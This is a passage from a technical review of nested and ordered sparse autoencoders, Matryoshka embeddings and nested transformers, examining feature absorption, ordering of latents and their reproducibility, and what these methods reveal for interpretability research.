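The protection depends on a cut falling between the two latents. If both belong to the same group, absorption saves an active latent without worsening the reconstruction, as in an ordinary SAE. The general concept must also contribute more to the reconstruction than the specific one. Suppose the activation on Lily were $u+5v$ instead of $u+v$. Separate latents would then give a total loss of 5 with the female-name latent first and 1 with the Lily latent first. A dictionary whose first latent is $u+5v$, active only on Lily, has a loss of 0.8,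 so absorption would give a lower loss even under the nested objective.

Nesting also tilts the general latent slightly away from the general concept's direction. If the activation on Lily is again $u+v$, tilting latent 1 towards $v$ lets prefix 1 capture part of $v$, but it makes prefix 2 less accurate on the other names. The total loss is lowest at a tilt of about 7°, which reduces it from 0.2 to 0.175.

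*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports a related distortion in a synthetic test with a tree of 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs preserved the relations between siblings but confused children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption and kept parents distinct from children, but the directions they learned for siblings had negative similarity, unlike those of the true concepts. A likely reason is that the parent latent's direction includes part of each child's direction, so each child's latent has to cancel the traces of its siblings.

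Costa and colleagues' own method selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It recovered both kinds of relation when siblings were not too similar, but it too did worse when they were. In this test, Matryoshka training therefore recovers the levels of the hierarchy correctly, but its directions are less reliable for measuring similarity between concepts on the same level.

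### Fixed groups and sampled prefixes

Two versions of the method appeared independently in December 2024. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, fixed the prefix lengths before training. Noa Nabeshima drew new lengths at random for each batch. The later joint paper by Bussmann and colleagues tested both.

Absorption can still occur within a fixed group, whereas a sampled prefix can end between any two latents. In the joint paper's synthetic experiment, each batch used ten prefixes, one of which was always the whole dictionary. The other lengths came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes, so a prefix seldom ends between two neighbouring latents far down the order.

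That experiment used 20 latents and a tree of features in which a child could appear only with its parent. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents were inactive whenever their children were active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active, and the latent directions matched the true features with only small overlaps.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, sampled and fixed prefixes performed about equally, though sampled prefixes were slightly worse for reading and removing concepts. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda suspect that fixed groups train more stably but acknowledge that sampling may prevent absorption within groups.

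Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found an advantage in sampling dictionary lengths uniformly. They focused on how well a shortened dictionary reconstructs the activations, while Bussmann and colleagues put more weight on concepts. Sampling trains the SAE on many more lengths, so it makes sense that it helps when someone cuts the dictionary at an arbitrary point.

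Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but the reconstructions preserved less of the language model's performance and automated interpretability scores dropped. With three groups, absorption rose and the reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance. Weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds brought the language model's loss close to that of an ordinary SAE but increased absorption.

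Bussmann and colleagues also tried stopping the losses of longer prefixes from adjusting earlier latents. Absorption improved when few latents were active, but other scores got worse. So early latents seem to benefit from training with later ones, even though they must be able to work alone.

### Results on TinyStories and Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues examined individual latents in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They first trained ordinary SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents. One latent in the 300-latent SAE responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. Its counterpart in the 1,000-latent SAE failed to activate on many occurrences of "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that still activated on them. This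 is one chosen case, so it shows what absorption looks like in a trained model but is little evidence of how common it is.

The larger experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained five SAEs, each on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), with averages ranging from 20 to 320 active latents per token. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with nested prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared these SAEs with six other types. The clearest comparison is with BatchTopK SAEs, which use the same activation rule without the nesting. These were the results with an average of 40 active latents per token:

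| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption test identifies which latents respond to the first letter of a word, using a linear probe on the raw activations as the reference. It then measures how often the main latents for a letter fail to activate on words that start with it while a latent for the specific word activates instead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found a similar gap at layer 8, with rates of about 0.03 and 0.29 for dictionaries of 36,864 latents.

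A tenfold reduction is unlikely to be noise, but the test covers only one family of concepts, first letters. These suit the method well because each letter is far more common than any one word that begins with it. The method could do worse on a rare general concept with a few prominent instances, as the example with $u+5v$ on Lily suggests.

Bussmann and colleagues tested sparse probing on 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. They averaged each latent's activation over a text, picked the most relevant latent, and fitted a classifier to it. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and highest of all the SAE types when few latents were active.

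The earlier experiment by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda gave mixed results on similar tasks. Scores sometimes fell as the dictionary grew, even though each larger dictionary contained the smaller ones. The researchers suspected that the test was not selecting the best latents. Since an SAE can score lower on this benchmark because it has more latents to choose from, the results are weak evidence in either direction.

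These tasks also have labels, and an analyst who has labels may not need an SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that, on the benchmark behind these tests, linear probes or small networks on raw activations often match or beat SAE latents. An SAE is mainly useful for suggesting concepts the analyst did not know to look for.

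Bussmann and colleagues measured concept erasure in two ways. In one, they trained a classifier on data in which a profession and a gender always occurred together, ablated the latents for gender, and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising the profession. In the other, they ablated the latents for one class and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably higher than the other types on both tests, though the paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give the numbers in the text. Because both tests measure the effect on classifiers trained to read the activations, they show that the latents separate one concept from another, but not that the language model uses those latents.

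Nesting somewhat reduces reconstruction accuracy, as expected, since absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently. Feeding the reconstructions back into Gemma-2-2B gave about the same next-word loss as with BatchTopK when many latents were active, and a somewhat higher loss when few were. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. For an analyst, the two percentage points lost to nesting matter less than the 30% of variance that the SAE leaves out. The concept in the two-unit example accounted for only 10% of the variance, so a concept of that size could be missing from the dictionary.

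The advantage also did not extend to networks trained to play chess and Othello. Researchers know which board features to expect in these networks, and Matryoshka SAEs recovered them about as well as other SAEs did. In the chess model, they did slightly worse when 150 or more latents were active. The layer studied had only 512 units, so 150 active latents is not very sparse.

### Nested or pruned

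An analyst could also train an ordinary SAE and sort its latents afterwards. Peter and Søgaard did this for the residual stream at the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. They sorted the latents by mean squared activation and kept only the first part of the list. This worked better than sorting by how often the latents were active. They compared the pruned SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs that had nested prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, all trained on 50 million tokens.

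The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations better at every length. Pruning a large sorted SAE to its top part still worked about as well as training an ordinary SAE at the smaller size, but pruning a large dictionary heavily gave worse results than pruning a medium one lightly. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to splitting, which spreads a feature's importance over many latents. If training didn't produce a general latent, sorting can't create one.

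They also conclude that pruned ordinary SAEs are more interpretable than Matryoshka SAEs. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use it to predict the latent's activation on new text. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for ordinary ones.

However, Peter and Søgaard scored the ordinary SAEs before pruning, reasoning that sorting does not alter the latents. Pruning still changes which latents remain, and that choice makes a large difference. In the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation was 0.57 for the full dictionary and 0.74 for the smallest prefix. A fair comparison would score the first 16,384 latents of both kinds of SAE. Until then, the result supports a claim only about whole dictionaries.

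In another comparison of whole dictionaries, however, Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs are about equally interpretable at layer 12. In the earlier layer 8 experiment, the shorter nested prefixes scored slightly higher than ordinary SAEs of the same size, and the later latents scored slightly lower. All the scores were between 0.84 and 0.88, and the researchers say the differences may be noise. This experiment and Peter and Søgaard's both suggest that an analyst who wants readable latents should start at the front of a nested dictionary.

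### An order for every latent

Fixed groups narrow a search only to a block of latents, which can contain thousands. In their Ordered SAE, Wang and colleagues make every latent its own group. Lengthening a prefix changes its reconstruction only when it adds an active latent, so an input with 80 active latents has at most 80 different partial reconstructions besides the constant. The training loss can therefore include every prefix instead of a random sample of them.

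Wang and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with a known dictionary of 100 atoms (the true feature directions) in 80 dimensions. Each input combined five atoms, and atoms earlier in the true order appeared more often. They scored each learned dictionary against the true one with the average cosine and rank correlation they also use to compare seeds.

| Method | Match to true atoms | Agreement with true order | Reconstruction error |
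|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, sampled prefixes | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.007 |

The figures are averages over ten seeds. The published standard deviation of the order score is 0.673 for fixed groups and 0.08 to 0.13 for the other methods. A single unusual run could not produce a spread that large, so either several runs differed widely from one another or the number is a misprint.

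Part of the Ordered SAE's advantage on this data may come from easier optimisation. A plain SAE can represent any solution that an Ordered SAE can, so its lowest achievable reconstruction error can't be higher. Yet the plain SAE's error was more than three times the Ordered SAE's, which suggests that training had not found a good solution.

Wang and colleagues, also surprised by the low error, ran a second experiment with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. When the atoms were about equally common, Ordered SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs with a fixed number of active latents all matched the true atoms at about 0.9. The Ordered SAE recovered the true order, but only roughly, with an agreement of about 0.5, and its reconstruction error was higher than that of the unordered SAEs. This experiment is probably the better guide to what ordering does when the alternatives also train well.

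### Testing the recovery proof

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a perfectly trained Ordered SAE recovers the true dictionary in the right order. They assume that each input is a combination of at most $m$ atoms with non-negative weights and that any $2m$ atoms are linearly independent. In Lemma 3.1, they state that any solution with the lowest nested loss also has the lowest loss for the full dictionary. Rippel and colleagues proved a similar result for linear autoencoders.

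The lemma fails in a small example constructed for this report. Two atoms $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and an angle of 60° between them. Each input is $a$ or $b$, with probability ½ each, and the SAE may use one active latent per input. The cut-off probabilities are $p(1)=0.6$ and $p(2)=0.4$.

| Dictionary | Loss of prefix 1 | Loss of prefix 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 is $a$, latent 2 is $b$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
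| Latent 1 is halfway between $a$ and $b$, latent 2 is unused | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the true dictionary, prefix 1 reconstructs nothing when the input is $b$, so its squared error is 1 on half of the inputs. The blended latent is 30° from both atoms, so it captures $\cos^2 30°=0.75$ of each input's squared length and leaves a squared error of 0.25 whichever atom appears.

No other solution beats the blend. If either input uses latent 2, prefix 1 reconstructs none of that input, so the nested loss is at least $0.6\times½=0.30$. If both inputs use latent 1, the halfway direction is the best one. The dictionary with the lowest nested loss therefore has a full-code loss of 0.25, even though a full-code loss of zero is possible. Adding a third, very rare atom in the same plane makes the example's two-atom dictionary overcomplete without changing the outcome.

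The proof has two errors. First, it assumes that removing an unused last latent lowers the nested loss unless the reconstruction is already perfect, but in the example latent 2 is unused and removing it changes nothing. Second, when the last latent is active on some inputs, the proof multiplies the matrix of reconstruction errors by the vector of that latent's activations and assumes the product is nonzero because both factors are, but a nonzero matrix times a nonzero vector can be zero.

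How likely is a blend in practice? Suppose two equally common atoms at an angle $\theta$ compete for latents $j$ and $j+1$, and no other latent is involved. The blend wins when

$$\frac{p(j)}{P(B\ge j)}>1-\cos\theta,$$

where $B$ is the cut-off. The left side is the probability that the cut falls right after latent $j$, given that it leaves $j$ in place. For a geometric prefix distribution with a rate of 0.9, this is always 0.1, so atoms less than about 26° apart would merge. With uniform cut-offs over 100 latents, the threshold is below 9° for latents 10 and 11 but reaches 60° for latents 99 and 100. Atoms at right angles never merge. Random directions in 80 dimensions are mostly close to perpendicular, so the failure of the lemma takes little away from the first synthetic experiment.

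Related concepts in a language model may well be closer together. Suppose Mary and Jane share the female-name direction $u$, and each adds a direction of the same length, perpendicular to $u$ and to the other's. They are then 60° apart, and their blend points mostly along $u$. A researcher who regards the names as the true features would call this blend an error, but it would be a rough success for someone looking for the general concept. The same pressure that violates the lemma also keeps general latents in a Matryoshka SAE.

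The main theorem's second problem is its claim that the atoms come out in order of frequency. Suppose there are two perpendicular atoms, one present in 60% of inputs with an activation of 1 and the other in the remaining 40% with an activation of 2. Putting the common atom first gives prefix 1 a loss of $0.4\times2^2=1.6$, while putting the rare one first gives 0.6, so the nested loss is lower with the rarer atom first. In the first synthetic experiment, every atom's activations came from the same distribution, so order by frequency matched order by contribution to the reconstruction. The two orders can differ in a language model, so a latent's position is not a reliable measure of how common its concept is.

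### Which latents return in a new run

Wang and colleagues tested whether separate training runs put the same concepts in similar positions. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and 80 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared 36 pairs of seeds. The rank correlation between the orders of two Ordered SAEs was nearly 0.8. For SAEs with fixed groups, it was near zero within the first 128 latents, which formed a single group, and about 0.5 when the comparison included later groups.

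Averaged over the whole dictionary, however, latents in two Ordered SAEs matched each other less well than latents in two Matryoshka SAEs. The Ordered SAEs matched better among the earliest latents but fell behind somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, they fell behind at about 128. On Gemma-2-2B, the Ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly less well, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar reconstruction losses.

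The late latents probably match poorly because they barely train. When Wang and colleagues trained two Ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on different text collections, the order agreed almost perfectly and the latents matched at 0.8. They attribute this partly to late latents staying close to their starting values. A high order correlation between runs with the same seed is therefore not evidence that the order is meaningful. Even with different seeds, analysts should check how far each latent moved during training before comparing its position.

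Undertrained latents may also affect the result from which Wang and colleagues conclude that small Ordered SAEs are more complete. They added latents from a dictionary of 65,536 to one of 4,096 and checked whether the reconstruction improved, which would mean that the small dictionary had missed something. It improved for 34% of latents with Ordered SAEs, 53% with sampled prefixes and 74% with BatchTopK. But a latent that has hardly trained would not improve the reconstruction either, so some of the difference could come from poor latents in the large dictionary.

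Nesting latents in groups does not by itself make them more reproducible. In the first synthetic experiment, latents from different seeds matched at 0.54 for fixed groups and 0.53 for sampled prefixes, compared with 0.57 for plain SAEs and 0.66 for Ordered SAEs. Martin-Linares and Ling likewise argue that Matryoshka training keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same ones appear in every run or at every sparsity level.

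To address this, they carry a core of useful latents from one training run to the next. After each run on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they used gradients to estimate how strongly the activation of each latent in the core and the first nested group affected the language model's next-word loss. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect, froze its encoder weights and retrained everything else from scratch. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 stayed in the core through the last two of seven cycles. SAEs built around these latents improved on several benchmark measures.

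The frozen weights carry over from one run to the next, so a latent can stay in the core without being rediscovered. The 197 latents remained useful to the language model's predictions when the rest of the SAE changed. Testing whether training also discovers them reliably would require repeating the whole procedure from independent seeds and comparing the resulting cores.

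## Nested embeddings and nested networks

Matryoshka training can also act on the network itself. Developers most often apply it to embeddings, the vectors a network outputs to represent whole inputs such as sentences or photographs. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, and search systems compare millions of them. Shorter embeddings save storage and time, so developers train embeddings that still work after their last entries are removed. As a result, analysts can study what the first units represent in large networks that already have nested outputs.

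### A loss at nine lengths

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, trained an image classifier whose embedding $z$ has 2,048 units. Instead of drawing random cut-offs, they chose nine prefix lengths, $\mathcal M=\{8,16,32,\dots,2048\}$, and added up the classification losses for all nine at every step:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M} c_m\,\ell\big(W^{(m)}z_{1:m},\,y\big).$$

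Here $z_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ units, $W^{(m)}$ is a linear classifier for that length, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The weights $c_m$ were all 1. Early units contribute to more of the losses than late ones, as in the Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, who took the idea from this method.

Each prefix was at least as accurate as a separate network trained with an embedding of that size. Late units also get a training signal at every step, which they rarely do under nested dropout with a geometric distribution. But as with grouped cut-offs in nested dropout, the loss does not order the units between two consecutive prefix lengths. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) points out that the units in each block, such as units 9 to 16, can still rotate into each other because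 no prefix ends between them. The blocks double in size, and the last one holds 1,024 units. If an analyst finds a concept in unit 1,500, the nested loss does not favor that unit over any other in the second half of the embedding.

Kusupati and colleagues found that accuracy rises smoothly at lengths between the nine trained lengths. This doesn't show that the units within a block are ordered. If a block's information is spread evenly over its units, cutting the block in half keeps about half of that information, and the accuracy is between those at the two nearest trained lengths.

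Fitting a separate classifier for each length leaves even more freedom, because each classifier, like a deep decoder, can subtract earlier units from later ones. Unit 2 may therefore hold a mixture even if a prefix ends after every unit. Separate classifiers determine what each prefix holds as a whole, but not what each unit adds. A more efficient version of the method shares one set of classifier weights across all lengths, which removes this extra freedom. Comparing prefixes by angle, as search systems do, generally removes it too.

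Talukder and colleagues apply the training loss at every prefix length and share the weights across lengths. For a linear autoencoder this gives PCA again, but they argue that the training loss determines the order, while earlier work on nested prefixes concentrated on reconstruction. They trained a linear encoder to maximise the spread between classes relative to the spread within them. On synthetic data, the units matched the ideal directions for this criterion almost perfectly and were sorted by how well they separate the classes. On pictures of clothing, the match was worse for every method they tried, which they attribute to the optimisation.

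A nonlinear classifier trained on handwritten digits, with supervision at every embedding length, needed only its first three units to reach nearly full accuracy, compared with about six for a network that instead penalised later units more heavily. The average size of a unit's activation was also more closely correlated with how well that unit alone could separate the digits, with a rank correlation of 0.956 compared with 0.850 for the penalised network. Both results are for small networks, and supervising every length takes more computation as the embedding grows.

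### How much a short prefix keeps

Zhou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *WeMM-Embedding*, describe a system that represents text, images, videos and documents in one space and runs in WeChat's search and recommendations. They tested the 2-billion-parameter version with embeddings of 64 to 2,048 units. With 256 units, it kept 98.7% of its full performance on both image and video tasks. Using 512 units raised this only to 99.2% for images and 98.8% for videos.

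Scanned pages and other visual documents lost more, perhaps because they contain so much text. Among the image and video tasks, shortening hurt classification least and retrieval most, especially at 64 and 128 units, probably because retrieval requires picking out one item among many similar ones, while classification requires only the category. At 256 units, all task types still kept more than 97%.

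These figures don't show how much the nesting contributes, because ordinary embeddings are redundant too. Dang, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *MIC*, publish scores for two sentence encoders built on the language model BERT, one trained with nesting and one without. Their scores on sorting bank customers' questions by topic imply the following shares of full-length performance.

| Units kept, out of 768 | Without nesting | With nesting |
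|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96% | 98% |
| 128 | 85% | 94% |
| 64 | 76% | 87% |
| 16 | 40% | 52% |

An arbitrary third of an ordinary embedding's dimensions does almost as well as the first third of a nested embedding's. The difference is much larger for shorter prefixes, so an analyst checking whether the order is meaningful should start with those.

### What the early units hold

Kusupati and colleagues grouped the 1,000 image classes into 31 broader ones. As they shortened the embedding, accuracy fell much less on the broad classes than on the narrow ones. With 8 units, the network often confused two classes within the same broad class, such as two kinds of snake. Some broad classes needed more units than others. Going from 8 to 16 units raised accuracy on garments by up to 11%, while songbirds were already easy to tell apart with 8.

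Separately trained networks with small embeddings showed the same general-to-specific pattern as nested embeddings, though they were less accurate, so the pattern does not seem to depend on nesting. A small embedding has room only for distinctions that reduce the loss a lot, and these probably include distinctions between broad classes. Nesting puts such an embedding at the front of a longer one.

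In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) tested the idea on deeper hierarchies and on encoders trained for text retrieval without any information about a hierarchy. They used two taxonomies, in which each concept is a kind of its parent concept. One has 8,033 Wikipedia concepts and three levels, and the other has 61 arXiv subject categories and two levels. For each concept, they found the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space and measured how many shared its label at a given depth of the taxonomy.

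They did this for prefixes of different lengths and compared each with two controls of the same length. The shuffled control puts all the units in a random order before cutting, and the reversed control keeps the last units instead of the first. The prefixes did better than both controls in all three encoders, and the advantage was largest at short lengths. The table shows how often a prefix beat the shuffled control across all combinations of length and depth, along with a separate effect size, $\eta^2$.

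| Encoder | Prefix beats shuffled | $\eta^2$, Wikipedia, depths 1 / 2 / 3 | $\eta^2$, arXiv, depths 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic (137M parameters) | 42 of 50 | .058 / .159 / .364 | .039 / .122 |
| jina-v3 (572M) | 50 of 55 | .067 / .181 / .400 | .078 / .205 |
| Qwen3 (600M) | 49 of 55 | .043 / .131 / .337 | .039 / .131 |

At full length, the prefix and the controls are the same vector, so the prefix can't win. These ties probably account for all five comparisons that jina-v3's prefixes didn't win, one at each depth. If prefixes were no better than shuffled units, the probability of at least this many wins would be below one in a million for each encoder, according to a sign test. The test overstates the evidence because it treats the comparisons as independent, when the 128-unit prefix contains the 64-unit prefix and the labels at different depths describe the same concepts. The agreement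 between three quite different encoders is more convincing than the p-values.

The effect sizes don't measure the order of the units. For a single unit, $\eta^2$ is the share of its variance that lies between groups of concepts with different labels. Kim and Joe average it over all the units in the embedding, so shuffling the units would not change the result. The average also tends to rise with the number of labels. If $k$ labels were assigned to $N$ concepts at random, its expected value would be $(k-1)/(N-1)$, and the Wikipedia taxonomy has 33 labels at depth 1 but 7,124 at depth 3. Kim and Joe acknowledge that the label counts make the depths hard to compare, and use $\eta^2$ only to check that the encoders behave alike.

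The controls show that early units hold more information about the taxonomy than later ones, but they don't establish that general concepts come first. Kim and Joe plot this advantage for the finest labels, where short prefixes also do better, so the early units may hold more information of every kind. A better test would be to draw a prefix curve for each depth of the taxonomy and see whether the curve for broad labels levels off first.

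Another of their checks comes closer. They used raw prefixes, without training anything, to guess which of two concepts is more general. The guesses were right for 69.1% of parent–child pairs and 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. They were at chance for siblings, as expected, since neither sibling should be more general. So the embeddings contain information about generality, but it is unclear whether nesting is the reason, because the same test wasn't run on an encoder trained without nesting.

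Single units did not correspond to the hierarchy. Kim and Joe tested whether a parent's coordinates are consistently no larger than its child's, and the original units did no better than randomly rotated ones. This is expected if the units within a block are interchangeable.

Kim and Joe built PEEL to extract the hierarchy explicitly. It passes the embedding through one linear layer with a ReLU, which has 128 outputs and about 98,000 weights. They trained this layer on 80% of the known links in the Wikipedia taxonomy to make every output for a parent no larger than the same output for its child. An algorithm then finds the tree that violates this rule least and, for Wikipedia, adds further links. On a score of overall similarity to the true graph, PEEL reached 0.885 for Wikipedia and 0.931 for arXiv, where it had no training links.

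This similarity score can be high even when a tree misses most of the true links. On arXiv, PEEL reproduced only 18 of the 60 true links. On Wikipedia, the score was nearly as high with the first 64 units (0.879) as with all 768 (0.906), but any two trees from different prefix lengths shared less than 18% of their combined links, and 99% of concepts changed parents at least once across the lengths. If the first units encoded the top of the hierarchy and later units added detail, longer prefixes should mostly extend the trees from shorter ones.

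### The order is a tendency, not a guarantee

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *SpecMRL* that Matryoshka training has no explicit constraint that puts the most useful information first. The method trains every prefix to do the task, but does not check that another choice of directions would perform worse.

The method rotates the encoder's embedding and applies the nested loss to prefixes of the result. The columns of the rotation are the eigenvectors of $WW^{\top}$, sorted by eigenvalue, where $W$ is a matrix learned in training. A second version computes the rotation from the embeddings of the current batch, much as in PCA. The table gives average scores on a standard collection of text tasks for encoders based on Qwen3-0.6B.

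| Share of units kept | Standard nesting | Sorted by batch statistics | Learned sorted basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.97 | 60.72 | 60.94 |
| 1/2 | 60.54 | 60.45 | 61.61 |
| 1/4 | 59.40 | 59.99 | 61.28 |
| 1/8 | 57.88 | 58.82 | 60.46 |
| 1/16 | 54.73 | 55.83 | 58.53 |

The learned basis improved the shortest prefix by 3.80 points but made no real difference at full length. For encoders based on two other language models, the gains at 1/16 of full length were 1.38 and 1.49 points. Evidently, better prefixes existed than the ones standard training produced. The PCA-like rotation helped much less, which suggests that variance is a poor guide to usefulness here.

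Some of the gain has causes other than sorting. In the main experiments, $W$ has 128 times as many columns as the embedding has units. With a square $W$, the score at 1/16 was 57.80, so about 0.7 of the 3.80 points came from the extra columns. Adding a trainable layer may also contribute.

PEEL's controls are compatible with this objection, because early units can be much better than randomly chosen ones and still be far from the best possible choice. An analyst can therefore start searching for a concept at the front of a nested embedding, but shouldn't conclude that the concept is unimportant if it isn't there.

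Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SMEC*, raise the similar problem that a fixed cut may throw away important units, and they propose learning which to keep. They also show that the losses for short prefixes produce larger gradients, so early units receive stronger and more variable updates than later ones. Their method instead shortens the embedding in stages, freezing the parameters for each length before moving to the next. At 128 units, it beat the best competing method by 1.9 points on OpenAI's text embeddings, which already had nested training, and by 1.1 points on another model's. The method combines several changes, so these gains don't measure how many useful units a fixed cut discards.

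Redundancy is a bigger problem for locating concepts. Dang and colleagues argue that nested training often leaves the same content in both the prefix and the remaining units. The nested loss rewards an early copy of a concept but does not directly penalise a later one. If an analyst finds the concept in the first 16 units and ablates them, the network may use the other copy. Dang and colleagues penalise correlations between the prefix and the rest, and spread the information more evenly within each prefix. On the banking test, this raised the score with 16 units from 46.4 to 59.5 for BERT, and from 40.6 to 44.1 for a smaller model.

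### Nesting every layer

Cutting an embedding shortens only the network's last vector. The network still uses every unit in the earlier layers to compute even the first 8 numbers. Running a smaller network requires nesting the hidden layers as well.

*MatFormer* (2023) does this for the feed-forward blocks of a transformer. Each smaller model uses the first $m$ hidden units of every block and keeps the residual stream at full width. Removing the later hidden units changes what the block adds to the whole residual stream, so the smaller model's activations differ from the larger model's from that point on.

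*Fully Nested Transformers* (2026) introduces StairFormer, a language model that preserves the prefix structure at every layer. Running the largest model produces exactly the activations that each smaller model would have produced alone, as prefixes of its own. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShellElastic*, use the same structure and explain how it works. Split the units of a layer into an early group $x_1$ and a late group $x_2$. Every weight matrix then has a block of zeros in the upper right:

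$$\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A&0\\B&C\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}Ax_1\\Bx_1+Cx_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The early group takes input only from itself, while the late group takes input from both. Elementwise nonlinearities preserve this pattern, and so does attention if no head spans two groups.

Normalisation needs more care because it usually divides every unit's value by the typical size of all the units' values. Suppose the early group has the values 3 and 4, and the late group has the value 12. Dividing by the root mean square of all three values turns the 3 into 0.40, so the early group depends on the late one. If each group is normalised using only its own units, the 3 becomes 0.85 whatever the late group's value is. Jin and colleagues normalise within each group, while StairFormer normalises over each prefix. In ShellElastic, each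 width also has its own output layer, and the prefixes are exact only at the group boundaries.

This structure reduces performance somewhat. At 1.13 billion parameters, StairFormer's score on a set of language benchmarks was within 11.1% of a standard transformer's. According to Jin and colleagues, StairFormer did worse than ordinary models of the same size at every width but offered a wider range of usable widths than *MatFormer*. They report that their own smaller models outperform *MatFormer*'s at the same number of parameters and come close to the performance of separately trained models.

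The main advantage for a search is that each prefix is a working model. The analyst can run a smaller model that was trained to work on its own, rather than zeroing units and risking activations that no input produces. Suppose the first 512 units of every layer are enough to make verbs agree with their subjects, but the first 256 are not. Then units 257 to 512 add something the smaller model lacks. One pass through the full network gives the activations for every width, so plotting the behaviour against width takes little extra computation.

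The 256-unit model might lack the concept of grammatical number, or it might represent whether a noun is plural but fail to identify which noun is the subject. Probing for number at both widths would help tell these cases apart.

Interventions are also easier to interpret, because influence runs in only one direction. If an experimenter copies the late group's activations from one input into the run on another, the early group stays unchanged in every later layer, so any change in the output must come through the late group. Copying the early group's activations can affect the output through either group, because both take input from the early group.

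Even when the small model can produce a behaviour, the large model may produce it differently. The large model has its own output layer and might rely on a second copy of the concept in the late group. The test shows that a prefix is sufficient for the small model, but not that the large model needs it. The search also locates a concept only to within a group of units, and its results apply to the nested network rather than to an ordinary one trained on the same data.

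The size of a group's activations is no better a guide than in an ordinary network. Jin and colleagues show that if all groups have the same initial weight scale and learning rate, and one group reads 16 times as many inputs as another, its values before the nonlinearity start about 4 times as large and change about 16 times as much in one update. Their training method removes this difference by rescaling both settings for each group. Without that correction, a late group could look more active than an early one just because it has more inputs.

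### Locating a behaviour with nested dropout

None of the papers discussed so far applies nested dropout inside a language model or a policy network (one that chooses actions) to locate a behaviour. Others may have tried it, but there are no results to report here. The nested transformers are the closest in design, but they were built to save computation. Kim and Joe look for concepts, but in the output embeddings of retrieval encoders, and they don't test any behaviour.

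Such a study might not have to train a model from scratch. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2026) adds nested subspaces to language models that are already trained. One adapted model could run with half the computation while losing five percentage points of accuracy. A researcher could nest a single layer, check that the behaviour remains, and find the shortest prefix that still produces it. Nesting would be worthwhile only if that prefix beat an equally short list of units chosen from the original layer by a probe or by their effect on the output.

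## Assigning named concepts to chosen units

An analyst who knows before training which concept matters can assign it a place in the network instead of searching for it afterwards. Nested training alone doesn't allow this, because the training loss determines what comes first in the ordering. The methods in this section add a way to tie a concept to a chosen unit, direction or region of the network.

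*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks labelled concepts and has a classifier predict from the highest-ranked ones. *AnyBottle* builds a similar ranking from unlabelled concepts and names them at the end. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which training examples update which units. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) uses a few labels to align a concept with a chosen direction.

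| Method | Labels needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked concept list | Every concept on the training images, plus the class | 2.6 points of accuracy with 16 concepts, compared with a model trained on only those 16 |
| Discovered concept list | The class only | At most 2.2 points below an unrestricted classifier on the same features |
| Gradient routing | A mark on the examples or words to be routed | A clear loss of accuracy in an image classifier, and worse predictions on ordinary text |
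| Concept anchoring | About 83 labelled examples per concept | None visible in a very small colour autoencoder |

The main objection to all of these methods is that assigning a concept to chosen units does not stop the network from also learning it elsewhere.

### Ranking labelled concepts

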